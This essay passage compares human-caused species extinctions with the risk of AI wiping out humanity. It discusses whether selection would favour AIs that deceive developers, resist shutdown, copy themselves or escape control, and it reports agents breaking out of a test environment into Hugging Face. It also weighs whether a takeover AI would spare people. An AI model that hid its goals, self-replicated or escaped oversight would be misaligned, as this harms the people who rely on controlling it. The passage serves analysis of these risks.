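Written records of extinctions cover the past five centuries, but researchers disagree about what they show. In 2023, Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich argued that genera of land vertebrates were disappearing at an accelerating rate, as part of a sixth mass extinction that threatened civilisation. Wiens and Saban checked this claim against plants and animals of all kinds in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (2025).

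They found 102 extinct genera, or 0.45 percent of the 22,760 that the International Union for Conservation of Nature had assessed. More than half were birds or mammals, but those groups had still lost less than 2 percent of their genera. About three quarters of the extinct genera had lived only on islands. Losses were highest in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s and have slowed since. Ceballos and Ehrlich had plotted a running total, which keeps rising even when the rate falls.

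A second study by the same pair examined 912 extinct species. It again found that losses of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago (Stolte, 2025, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*). Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) reports that Hawaii accounted for almost a quarter of the island losses and that three quarters of the species lost on continents lived in rivers and lakes.

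Robert Cowie, Philippe Bouchet and Benoît Fontaine objected to how Wiens and Saban had calculated losses in an earlier article. They said that dividing known extinctions by all known species counts every unchecked species as a survivor. The Arizona Daily Star (2025) reported that about 300 of the roughly 6,000 mollusc species that specialists have evaluated are extinct (5 percent), and that tens of thousands of others have not been evaluated.

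The study of genera avoids this mistake by counting only those that assessors had looked at. But assessors don't choose species at random. Wiens and Saban found 32 insect genera with living members in which the only assessed species was extinct. If assessors of molluscs also seek out extinct species, 5 percent is too high for molluscs in general. A count of known extinctions is certainly too low, because many small species die out before anyone names them.

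Ceballos and Ehrlich also objected to measuring losses only by the number of extinct species. In Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*, Ehrlich says that this count means little if all the insects disappear "except a small population of each one". The same objection applies to AI risk, because humanity could survive as a species even if nearly everyone died.

Wiens and Saban answered their critics in *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported* (2025), but the title exaggerates the disagreement between the two sides. Wiens told Science News that climate change could still drive 30 or 40 percent of all species extinct within a century. He objects to calling this a mass extinction because the usual threshold is 75 percent.

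How soon the world might cross that threshold depends almost entirely on which species are assumed to die out and how fast. Hatfield and colleagues describe a 2011 calculation for amphibians, birds and mammals. If every threatened species died out within a century and losses continued at that pace, these groups would lose 75 percent of their species in about 240 to 540 years. If only the critically endangered species died out, over 500 years, reaching 75 percent would take between 4,450 and 11,330 years. Hatfield and colleagues conclude that present losses fall far short of those in the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, but will become the largest since then unless the rate falls considerably.

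The claim that humans have already caused a sixth mass extinction overstates the case. The argument about AI does not depend on that claim, since one extinction in the right circumstances would be enough to prove that such an outcome is possible.

The slowdown in extinctions since about 1900 is harder to reconcile with the comparison. Human power over nature has grown enormously since then, so extinctions should have become more frequent if power and indifference were all that mattered. Wiens and Saban suggest that conservation has saved some birds and mammals, and that many of the most vulnerable genera had already gone extinct. Both explanations are probably true, but only the first is encouraging, because it means that a powerful species started to care about others and succeeded in protecting some of them. Mongabay also warns that farming, pollution and warming now threaten species on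 the continents, which can decline for a long time before going extinct.

### Hunters, builders and stowaways

Human-caused extinctions fall into three rough groups, according to what people were trying to do:

| What people did | What they wanted | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Killed the animals | Meat, skins, horn or fewer pests | Steller's sea cow, gone within 30 years of its discovery by Europeans in 1741 |
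| Changed the land | Farms, timber, towns | The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on dunes that San Francisco built over |
| Carried other species | Trade, food, pest control | Many tree snails of French Polynesia |

People hunted Steller's sea cow to extinction, as they did the rhinos in Tegmark's analogy. The Xerces blue butterfly is a real case of the anthill analogy, in which a construction project destroys the ants as a side effect. It died out after San Francisco's builders covered its dune habitat with houses.

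People speaking about AI seldom mention the last group, though it accounts for a large share of the recorded losses. In the 1970s, officials in French Polynesia released a predatory snail from Florida, the rosy wolfsnail, to control giant African snails that were eating crops, but it preferred the small native tree snails. *Extinction accounts* reports that 52 percent of the species in their family died out within ten years, the fastest such loss known. Some others survive because zoos bred them. The officials had no hostility toward the tree snails, but the predator they released could reproduce, and they could not recall it.

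The brown tree snake did similar damage on Guam, where it arrived around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo. It wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, including a crow that now lives in the wild only on a neighbouring island. Crows belong to one of the most intelligent families of birds. The snake is a better example for the Noema essay's point than Devonian plants are, because nobody disputes the cause of the losses and the snake is plainly less intelligent than the crow. But the snake could not have crossed the Pacific without people, and the essay leaves out this kind of dependence.

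Each group's share of the damage depends on the place and the period. Algeo and Shen think that hunting and the loss of predators that competed with hunters were the main causes until about 250 years ago, and that habitat loss has been the main cause since. For the extinctions in Saban and Wiens's data, Stolte reports that introduced species were the most frequent cause on islands and habitat loss the most important on continents. Hatfield and colleagues cite a study in which introduced species contributed to a third of recorded animal extinctions and a quarter of plant extinctions. Many species faced more than one threat, so the shares cannot simply be added up.

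The record for birds is unusually detailed. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* links introduced species to the loss of 82 species and 70 subspecies since 1500. Predation played a part in 117 of these cases, habitat damage in 31, disease in 29 and competition in only six.

The newcomers mostly ate the natives rather than outcompeting them, which is evidence against Moravec's rule about superior competitors. But this depends on what counts as competition. When a farmer clears a forest, people take land that forest birds also need. Ecologists record this as habitat loss, but it is also displacement in the ordinary sense, and it is now the greatest threat to endangered species. If we count it as competition, then competition is the main way humans endanger wildlife today.

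Disease does not fit well into any of the Noema essay's three routes. Chytrid fungus, which people have spread around the world, has killed off frogs in remote and well-protected forests. An AI economy might cause similar harm by releasing an engineered microbe to clean up waste or protect a crop. This could happen without any intelligence in the microbe or ill will from whoever released it. The scenario is speculative, but it resembles actual extinctions more closely than the example of a builder flooding an anthill does.

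### Whether people resemble the victims

Animals that live only on islands are much more likely to go extinct than others. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* finds that 3.12 percent of land vertebrates that live only on islands have gone extinct since 1500, against 0.30 percent of the rest. Many island birds had evolved without ground predators and could not fly. When a species has a small range, rats from one ship or a single bad storm can also reach all of it. Storms and erosion ruined the only known home of the Bramble Cay melomys, a rodent from a tiny island off Australia. It was the first mammal whose extinction scientists blamed almost entirely on human-caused climate change.

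Large animals are also at risk, because there are usually fewer of them and they take longer to replace their dead.

Humans share some of these weaknesses. The average adult weighs more than 44 kilograms, which makes us megafauna, and few large animals take longer to grow up. But unlike a flightless rail on a Pacific island, we number more than eight billion, live on every continent, and eat almost anything. Judging by the extinction record since 1500, a species with those traits should be very safe.

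Abundant species can also go extinct. Passenger pigeons numbered in the billions in the early nineteenth century, but the last one died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914, after decades of commercial hunting and deforestation. In 1875 a single swarm of Rocky Mountain locusts over the American plains may have held trillions of insects, but nobody has collected a live specimen since 1902. The leading explanation is that the locusts retreated between outbreaks to a few river valleys to lay their eggs, and that settlers ploughed, grazed and flooded those valleys. Settlers seem to have wiped out the locusts by accident, after farmers had spent years trying to kill them with little success.

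People have no single breeding ground, but they get about half their calories from rice, wheat and maize, and much of the harvest depends on manufactured fertiliser. An economy that took over the best farmland or the fertiliser factories could therefore do more harm than the amount of land it occupied would suggest. Unlike locusts, people could see what was happening and plant other crops, if they still had land to grow them on.

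A wide range protects a species because disasters are usually local. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a species has ten separate populations, each with a 10 percent chance of dying out in a given century. If the disasters are independent, the chance that all ten populations die out in the same century is one in ten billion. A single cause with a 1 percent chance per century of wiping out every population at once is a hundred million times more likely to end the species. Adding populations would not lower that 1 percent, because they protect a species only against disasters that strike them independently.

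Mammoths had lived across much of the northern hemisphere, but hunters and a changing climate reached nearly all of that range. Hatfield and colleagues report that a small range does not consistently predict which species die out in mass extinctions, and that today's patterns may not hold if current losses grow. They also note that chytrid fungus does not affect frogs of one size more than another. A study of island animals found a significant difference between island species and the rest in every class of land vertebrates except amphibians.

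Our wide geographic range would help more in some AI scenarios than in others. It would help a great deal against local harms, such as Hawking's reservoir or machines poisoning one region's water. It would help less against an economy that spread from region to region, although people elsewhere would have some warning. It would do little against waste heat that made the whole planet too hot, and almost nothing against a structure around the sun that cut off its light.

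Do the Math assumes that large, hungry mammals like humans would not survive a mass extinction. The asteroid impact that ended the dinosaurs partly supports this, since hardly any land animals heavier than about 25 kilograms survived it, apart from relatives of the crocodile. But humans, unlike those animals, can store grain and heat greenhouses, so a few thousand well-prepared people might outlast a disaster that killed every wild animal their size. They would have a better chance after an asteroid impact than beside an expanding machine economy, because the dust would eventually settle, while the machines would keep using the land.

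## Whether AI systems would compete like an evolving species

The brown tree snake cleared Guam's forests of birds by hunting and breeding, which natural selection had made it good at before it reached the island. AI systems have no such history. A program built to translate documents, for example, has no ancestors that survived by competing for food. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 article on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, argues that much speculation about an AI takeover is based on the mistaken expectation that engineered systems will behave like organisms.

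The comparison with displaced species would be stronger if something like natural selection were shaping AIs. Researchers disagree about whether this is happening and what sort of AI it would produce.

### What natural selection requires

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants reproduce more than others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) stresses that all three can hold outside biology.

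| Condition | In animals | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mutation, and the mixing of parents' genes | Differences in training, instructions, tools or stored memories |
| Inheritance | Genes pass from parent to offspring | A new version keeps some of an older one's code, instructions or learned parameters |
| Differences in reproduction | Some animals leave more surviving young | People copy some systems and drop others, or systems copy themselves at different rates |

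Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that auditors check any system of AI agents for these properties. The auditors would also check whether the system can start new copies of itself and what it can reach, such as cloud servers or robots.

Some research systems already come close to meeting Lewontin's conditions. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, has a language model produce a changed version, tests the result on programming problems, and keeps useful changes for later generations. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what decides which variants reproduce, so a pigeon breeder's flock meets them. Most of the dispute about AI is over who or what would make that decision.

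### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known version of the argument in 2023. He claims that, because of competition, natural selection rather than designers' intentions will determine which AIs spread, and that natural selection tends to favour selfishness.

By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an individual's information, often at others' expense, whether or not the individual intends this. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for every cub would soon become rare.

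In the AI version of natural selection, companies give their agents different goals and limits. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things the first can't, so it tends to do better and more companies copy it. Hendrycks expects similar pressure to favour agents that deceive people, gather power and avoid shutdown. Companies would also stop checking their agents' decisions after months without having to correct one. Since AIs might go through many generations in minutes, their character could change a great deal before anyone noticed. One careful laboratory could not prevent this by building a safe AI, because less scrupulous AIs would outcompete it.

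The example of the two companies is persuasive only if the laxer agent earns more by breaking the law, which depends on how often the authorities catch it and how heavily they fine its owner.

Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly. He says that an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly, even without any intent. By that standard, a dishwasher that replaces a kitchen hand would be selfish too. It is easy to predict AIs that are selfish in this sense, but competition would have to favour much more specific traits to produce AIs that seek dominance over people, which is the frightening prediction.

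### Dogs, cats and domesticated AI

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, the minimal definition Hendrycks uses to argue that natural selection applies to AI. They object that his conclusion about selfishness fits only blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners.

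Dogs meet the minimal definition, and many breeds are meek and obedient. People often killed dogs that attacked them, or at least stopped them from breeding, so aggression towards people made a dog less likely to have puppies.

The usual test of domestication is whether humans control an animal's reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most of them choose their own mates. An animal that escapes and breeds on its own has gone feral. Today's AIs are domesticated in this sense, because developers decide which systems to train, release and withdraw. Domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since an army could select them for killing, just as people have bred some dogs to fight.

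A clever AI might work out what its developers were selecting for and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would already have to be selfish to have a reason to pretend, so the pretence cannot explain how selfishness evolved. The reply is right about selfishness, but an AI with any goal its developers would want to remove, such as making paperclips, might have a reason to hide it. Boudry and Friederich leave such cases aside because natural selection would not be the cause, though they admit that this would be little comfort to the victims.

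They do agree with Hendrycks that it would be gravely dangerous if AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed with one another for computing time and money, because selection could then favour those that resisted shutdown and sought dominance.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, argued in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in PNAS, that this danger may be close. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, much as they do with domestic animals. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment, much as it does for feral animals.

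Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, is evidence that software can evolve in an ecosystem. Self-copying programs competed there for memory and processor time. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive parts of copying and took what they needed from nearby programs. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Nobody had written these strategies. Tierra shows that blind selection can produce exploitation in software, though cooperative programs also evolved there and no program escaped.

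*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a virus that manipulates mammals without having a brain. An evolving AI might therefore be dangerous long before it matched human intelligence.

Antibiotics illustrate a different problem, that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 copies of a self-replicating program has a trait that helps it hide. Each clean-up deletes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of those with the trait, and the survivors then multiply at the same rate. The first clean-up would look like a great success because it would delete about 99 percent of all copies. But copies with the trait would make up 0.5 percent of the population after that clean-up, 20 percent after the second and 93 percent after the third.

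Müller and his colleagues also question the comparison with livestock. Farmers bred maize for bigger cobs and cattle for milk, and neither change made the plant or animal harder to control. Developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which could help an AI deceive them or escape. Boudry replies in a later essay that chess programs are now far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. But skill at chess is of little use outside chess, whereas an agent that is good at finding weaknesses in software could use that skill to escape. Boudry's more general point, that ability does not create a wish to escape, is stronger.

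The main recommendation in the PNAS paper is that AI reproduction remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". This follows from the argument about antibiotics, since anything less would select for evasion. But such control is very hard to achieve once developers have published models for anyone to download and modify. Rana and Singh suggest rules that auditors could check. Developers would keep records of each agent's ancestry and test that they could shut it down. No agent could acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.

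### The exchange in PNAS

In a short commentary published in PNAS in July 2026, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought the paper overstated how near it was. He makes the case at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

Müller and his colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine as edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose its programming tests, and so decided which agents would have descendants. Müller and his colleagues also argued that when anyone can copy and alter a model, so many people select among versions that the situation is more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares these people to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who created medieval crops and breeds without a central plan. Their varied tastes would make it less likely that all AIs evolved in one direction. If some of them bred AIs for fraud, he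 would blame the fraudsters rather than blind evolution.

Boudry thinks even feral AIs would probably not end the world. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and says parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He mentions the large animals that humans wiped out as an exception.

Other exceptions include the rosy wolfsnail and the chytrid fungus. Like them, a self-copying AI would meet victims with no evolved defences against it, and it might not need people to survive. Boudry's better argument is that feral AIs would have to compete with tame ones that could defend people, whereas the birds of Guam had no comparable protection from snakes.

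In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm might be irreversible. They also argue that breeders of complex AIs can judge them only by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. A system that fails disastrously once in a million tasks has about a 99 percent chance of passing 10,000 tests. Finally, they cite experiments in which AIs copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that these abilities did not evolve, but think the abilities could allow evolution to begin.

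In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that today's AIs have no interests to serve. He argues that a moth's misleading wing pattern affects how many copies of its genes survive, whereas nothing about a deployed language model's future depends on how well it deceives anyone. This seems too strong, because companies keep and build on models that users like, and Boudry himself describes current models as sycophantic. He is right that developers retrain models when they catch them deceiving people, but this doesn't discourage deception that developers fail to notice.

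A reader of the essay cited the recent incident in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in makes it hard to defend Boudry's claim that AIs have always been under "total domestication". But it was not evolution, because the agents did not leave lasting copies that varied and passed on whatever had helped them spread.

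Despite all this, Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating agents.

### Whether a market is a breeder

The remaining disagreement is about who controls reproduction while AIs are still products. Hendrycks thinks competition between companies takes that control away from people. Boudry and Friederich think people keep it, as customers and regulators, and that competition can even make a technology safer. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they do not trust. Security failures that came to light after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements and contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

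*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what a market can select for. The researchers gave arithmetic problems to groups of 20 agents that ran on the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token, or piece of text, they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

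After 25 rounds, average accuracy had risen from 37 to 94 percent in the market that fined errors and fallen from 37 to 10 percent in the market that charged for text. Agents in the second market initially used about 309 tokens per answer and lost roughly 209 units a round, which would have bankrupted a typical agent in its fifth round. The survivors had instructions to keep silent and skip the working, and the model was bad at arithmetic without working. No agent knew the payment rules or received any feedback, so none could have planned this.

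Accuracy did not fall when the researchers instead replaced agents at random, which indicates that the market caused the collapse. The experiment used a single model and an unusually careless buyer who paid in full for wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that bad agents would do worse wherever someone checks their work.

People wrote the rules of that market, but nobody in it wanted wrong answers. If "human control" means only that people's purchases decide which AIs spread, the market was under human control and still produced something useless. For people to get AIs with the traits they would choose, buyers also have to notice bad traits and care about them. Air passengers do both, because crashes are public and the passengers are on board. Someone who buys a cheap AI service may never learn that it misleads other people, and may not mind if it does. In Critch's story of competing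 firms, most of the harm falls on people outside the transactions. Markets can therefore select for some of the traits people want, as a breeder would, but laws are needed to secure the others.

### When AIs choose their successors

Boudry and Friederich doubt that very capable AIs would undergo blind selection, because such AIs would design their own successors. The process would therefore involve foresight, though it would be the AIs' foresight rather than humans'.

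Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model agents that generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. In each generation, one of two actions succeeds, and individuals that chose the other leave no offspring. If an action succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction *p* of its members choose it, because a lineage that always bets on one action dies out the first time the other succeeds. When the fraction is *f* instead, the growth lost per generation is

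*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Suppose the action succeeds 80 percent of the time but the agents' evaluator is wrongly set to target 50 percent. The loss is about 0.19 per generation, so after ten generations the lineage is roughly a seventh of the size it could have reached. Searching through more variants only brings the agents to the wrong target sooner, while their scores keep improving.

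Natural selection can eventually correct the error in this model, because the right behaviour is by definition the one that makes a lineage grow. People could rely on a similar correction only if the AIs that spread fastest were also the ones people wanted. Foresight rules out blind selection, but people with foresight can still choose a bad target.

### Humans and AI as one organism

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) warned that self-replicating AIs could spread beyond human control. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, asks whether humans and AIs could become a single unit of evolution rather than rivals, as separate microbes once merged into the complex cell. For that to happen, the human and the AI would have to reproduce together, so that selection acted on the pair.

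Rainey describes two ways humans and AI might form a new evolutionary unit. Self-copying AIs could form partnerships with humans, or AI could become part of human development and be passed from one generation to the next. A child might grow up with an AI that had helped raise the child's parents. Central AI systems that never reproduce could also change how humans evolve, but would not form a new unit with them.

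He also gives an example of the opposite outcome. A few cancers, including one in dogs and one in Tasmanian devils, spread from animal to animal as independent lineages. Each began as one animal's own cells and now lives at the expense of other animals. An AI lineage that started as a human product could likewise become a partner or a parasite.

Merging with AI systems might protect humans from extinction, since neither partner could then reproduce alone, but the parts of a new evolutionary unit usually lose much of their independence. The ancestors of mitochondria, for example, survived by becoming components of other cells, and humans might not be the dominant partner in a merger with AI.

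### Dangers that do not need selfish AIs

If Boudry and Friederich are right, the comparison with an invading species loses much of its force, but the other extinction arguments lose much less. The indifference argument does not depend on AIs having rivals or descendants, so the case for domestication does not refute it, though Boudry considers the reasoning behind it weak too. The oxygen comparison does not depend on AIs being selfish, since obedient machines could do the same kind of damage.

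Domesticating a species guarantees little to anyone except its owner. Cattle are mostly docile, and people control their breeding almost completely. Yet people have cleared more of the Amazon rainforest for cattle pasture than for any other purpose, and the animals that lived there lost their habitat.

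## Whether AI would have reasons to keep humans alive

The ranchers who cleared the Amazon did not need the monkeys and tapirs that lived there, could not bargain with them, and cared more about raising cattle. An AI might need people to build and repair the machines it runs on, could bargain with them because it can talk, and might care about them because its makers train it on human writing. Any of these could give it a reason to keep humans alive even after it became much more powerful than they are.

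### Needing people

Richards and colleagues base much of their argument on AI's dependence on people. People supply AI systems with energy, raw materials, chips and networks, and the systems cannot maintain themselves without this help. The essay compares this dependence to people's dependence on oxygen-producing plants. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to recognise that it needs people and protect them, which would make cooperation much more likely than competition.

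AI Impacts, a research group, adds that much of the knowledge needed to run power grids and make chips exists only in the minds of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship. Even other companies have struggled to copy it. An AI that killed these engineers would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. To be confident of managing alone, it would first have to rebuild the whole supply chain and check that it worked, which people would probably notice.

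An AI that depended on humans as humans depend on plants might still need only some of them. People cannot live without plants, but they have cleared about a third of the world's forests since they began farming, and they look after wheat much better than orchids. An AI that needed chip engineers and power station crews would have a reason to protect those workers and the people who feed them, but together they might be a small part of the world's eight billion people.

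Richards and colleagues also concede that the protection could end. If mining, shipping, power generation, chip-making and data centre construction were all automated, an AI might decide that people were a drain on resources. Their disagreement with more worried writers is therefore largely about how long full automation will take. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls the end point "self-sufficient AI". Such an AI would have the factories, mines and robots to keep increasing its numbers without any human mental or physical labour. If a plague killed everyone, it would keep its power stations running and its machines repaired.

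Nobody had built anything close to this by late 2026. Software in a data centre can move work away from a failed server, but technicians still replace the server. Robots carry silicon wafers around chip factories, while engineers install and repair the machines that process them. According to AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and language models can control robot arms and fly drones. Running a copper mine would require far more than these skills. *The Industrial Explosion* reports that the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. A thousandfold increase would take about 60 years at that pace, or about ten if robots built more robots and their number doubled every year.

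Richards and colleagues expected robotics to lag behind AI because software improves and copies itself faster than physical machines can. AI Frontiers replies that robots are held back by a lack of intelligence rather than by their hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they lacked a mind able to use them in unfamiliar situations. If so, progress in AI will remove much of the obstacle, but not all of it, because some physical processes, such as concrete setting, take time however capable the designer is.

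People might also still be needed when they are no longer in charge. *The Industrial Explosion* describes an early stage in which AIs direct human workers. It estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold, because workers would be more productive, organisations would run better and more people would do manual jobs. In such an economy, AI would depend on human labour more than ever.

An AI could stop protecting people before it was fully self-sufficient if it had enough robots and spare parts to survive until it could build the rest. Its existing chips might last for years, and if people were gone, the electricity their homes had used would be available for data centres. This would still be the gamble AI Impacts describes, but the odds would improve with every robot companies built. An AI that expected people to shut it down soon might accept worse odds than one that could wait.

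### Trading with ants

People who suggest that a powerful AI would trade with humans often hear the reply that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks this reply underestimates ants, which could clean the insides of pipes, dig tunnels for cables, look for leaks inside walls and drive pests off crops. Humans could not force them to do most of this work. Grace thinks humans don't trade with ants because humans cannot tell them what work to do or promise them something in return.

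Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so $5 might tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants that strips a 1.5-kilogram marsupial in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner charges about $35 an hour to do the same job.

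The main obstacle to trading with ants is that people cannot talk to them, but an AI could talk to people. Grace points out that even being able to tell ants to leave the house or die would benefit both people and ants. The builder in Hawking's story could have saved the ants with a warning, provided they had somewhere else to go.

Communication makes a bargain possible, but the stronger party also needs a reason to prefer one. Grace mentions that farmers have used ants to control pests since about the year 400. This required no negotiation, because ants eat insects anyway. People have also got a great deal of work out of animals they couldn't talk to, usually by taking it rather than trading for it.

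Grace accepts that AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, and that humans will then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. But that point might come long after AIs become powerful, and until then people could keep a number of niche jobs. Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in response. He expects trade to stop once an AI can turn a person's atoms into "an even better trading partner". Less exotic technology would be enough for his argument, such as a robot that did a person's job for less than the cost of feeding the person.

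The economic principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo in 1817, offers an apparent reason for AI to keep humans alive. It shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each concentrates on what it gives up least to produce. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* notes that some people take this as a reason to trust powerful AIs.

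A made-up example shows what the result covers. An AI uses 1 unit of energy to do a repair and 0.1 units to produce a design. A person uses 10 units a day on food, housing and heat, and can do either two repairs or one design in that time. The AI is more efficient at both jobs. But by doing a repair it gives up ten designs, whereas the person gives up only half of one. Suppose the person does two repairs and the AI pays with 15 designs. The AI has spent 1.5 units to save 2, and the person has 15 designs instead of one. Both are better off than they would be alone. The AI has another option, however:

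| What the AI does | What it gains each day |
|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | Nothing |
| Trades designs for repairs | 0.5 units of energy |
| Takes the energy the person lives on | 10 units, less the cost of taking it |

Ricardo's result guarantees that trading with the person beats leaving them alone but, as *Comparative Advantage and AI* points out, not that it beats killing them and taking their property. In the example, the person would be worth keeping alive only if their work saved the AI more than 10 units a day, or if taking the energy meant a fight that used a lot of resources. Today's power station workers would be worth keeping, because their work is worth far more to AI than the food they eat. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that an AI that needed human work could force people to do it.

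Someone with no land or savings could not earn enough to live on, even if the AI never stole anything. The AI would pay at most 2 units for two repairs, since it could do them itself for that, and the person needs 10 to live. Yudkowsky makes this point with horses in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He argues that Ricardo's arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist, but a horse's work is not always worth the hay it needs to live.

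Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, which is more hopeful about human work, agrees that the theory doesn't determine how the two sides divide their gains. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* also accepts that people guaranteed work could still earn too little to eat. It expects people to do better than horses because humans will own the AIs and spend much of their new wealth on things other humans can provide. That may well be right while human ownership lasts. But this protection depends on property rights, so the argument gives little reason to expect protection from an AI that no longer respects them.

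Yudkowsky also cites the European settlement of the Americas, where peaceful trade was not always the most profitable choice for the newcomers. *Comparative Advantage and AI* rightly calls it "wildly mistaken" to suppose that Europeans hardly traded with Native Americans. The fur trade lasted for more than two centuries and enriched people on both sides. But many of the nations that supplied the furs still lost their land once settlers wanted to farm it and were numerous enough to take it.

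Some AI researchers hope that an AI would value people for reasons other than commerce. Schmidhuber has suggested that an AI that loved simple explanations would love humans, who are good at finding them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, hopes that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would find people interesting. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the example of an AI that loves symmetry (*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*). It could make more symmetrical things out of the atoms in people, even though people are fairly symmetrical and make a lot of wheels. If it insisted on humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using few resources. An animal's usefulness gives its owner a reason to keep it, but also a reason to redesign it. Farmers who wanted more meat, for example, bred chickens with breasts so large that some cannot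 walk.

### How much care would be enough

People protect many animals they have no use for. Governments and donors spend more than $100 billion a year on nature, which has helped the mountain gorilla recover. Christiano thinks an AI could care about humans far less than this and still keep them alive. In his comments on Soares's post, he estimates that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend more than that on helping strangers, and even on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

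Yudkowsky did a similar sum for sunlight. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. If AIs built a shell around the sun, they could leave a hole so that light still reached Earth. The fraction of sunlight they would lose is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit. With *r* as Earth's radius and *d* as its distance from the sun, this is

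π*r*² ÷ 4π*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The same fraction of French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky observes that Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect $77 from him. He could easily spend that much on something, but whether he did would depend almost entirely on whether he wanted it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less here than it appears. Their dispute is over whether an AI would want humanity to survive. Neither thinks an AI would keep people alive just because doing so took few resources, and Yudkowsky's argument allows that an AI that truly wanted humanity to survive could provide those resources. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on Earth, would power all of them.

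Christiano argues that humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, care a little about weaker creatures. Humans have many messy preferences, and some of them are kind. AIs will probably have messy preferences too. Developers reward them for seeming kind and train them on the writing of people who value kindness, which is arguably more encouragement than evolution gave humans. One example cannot show that kindness is common among powerful minds, but Christiano thinks it is reason enough not to be nearly certain that AIs will lack it. He still sees around a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people.

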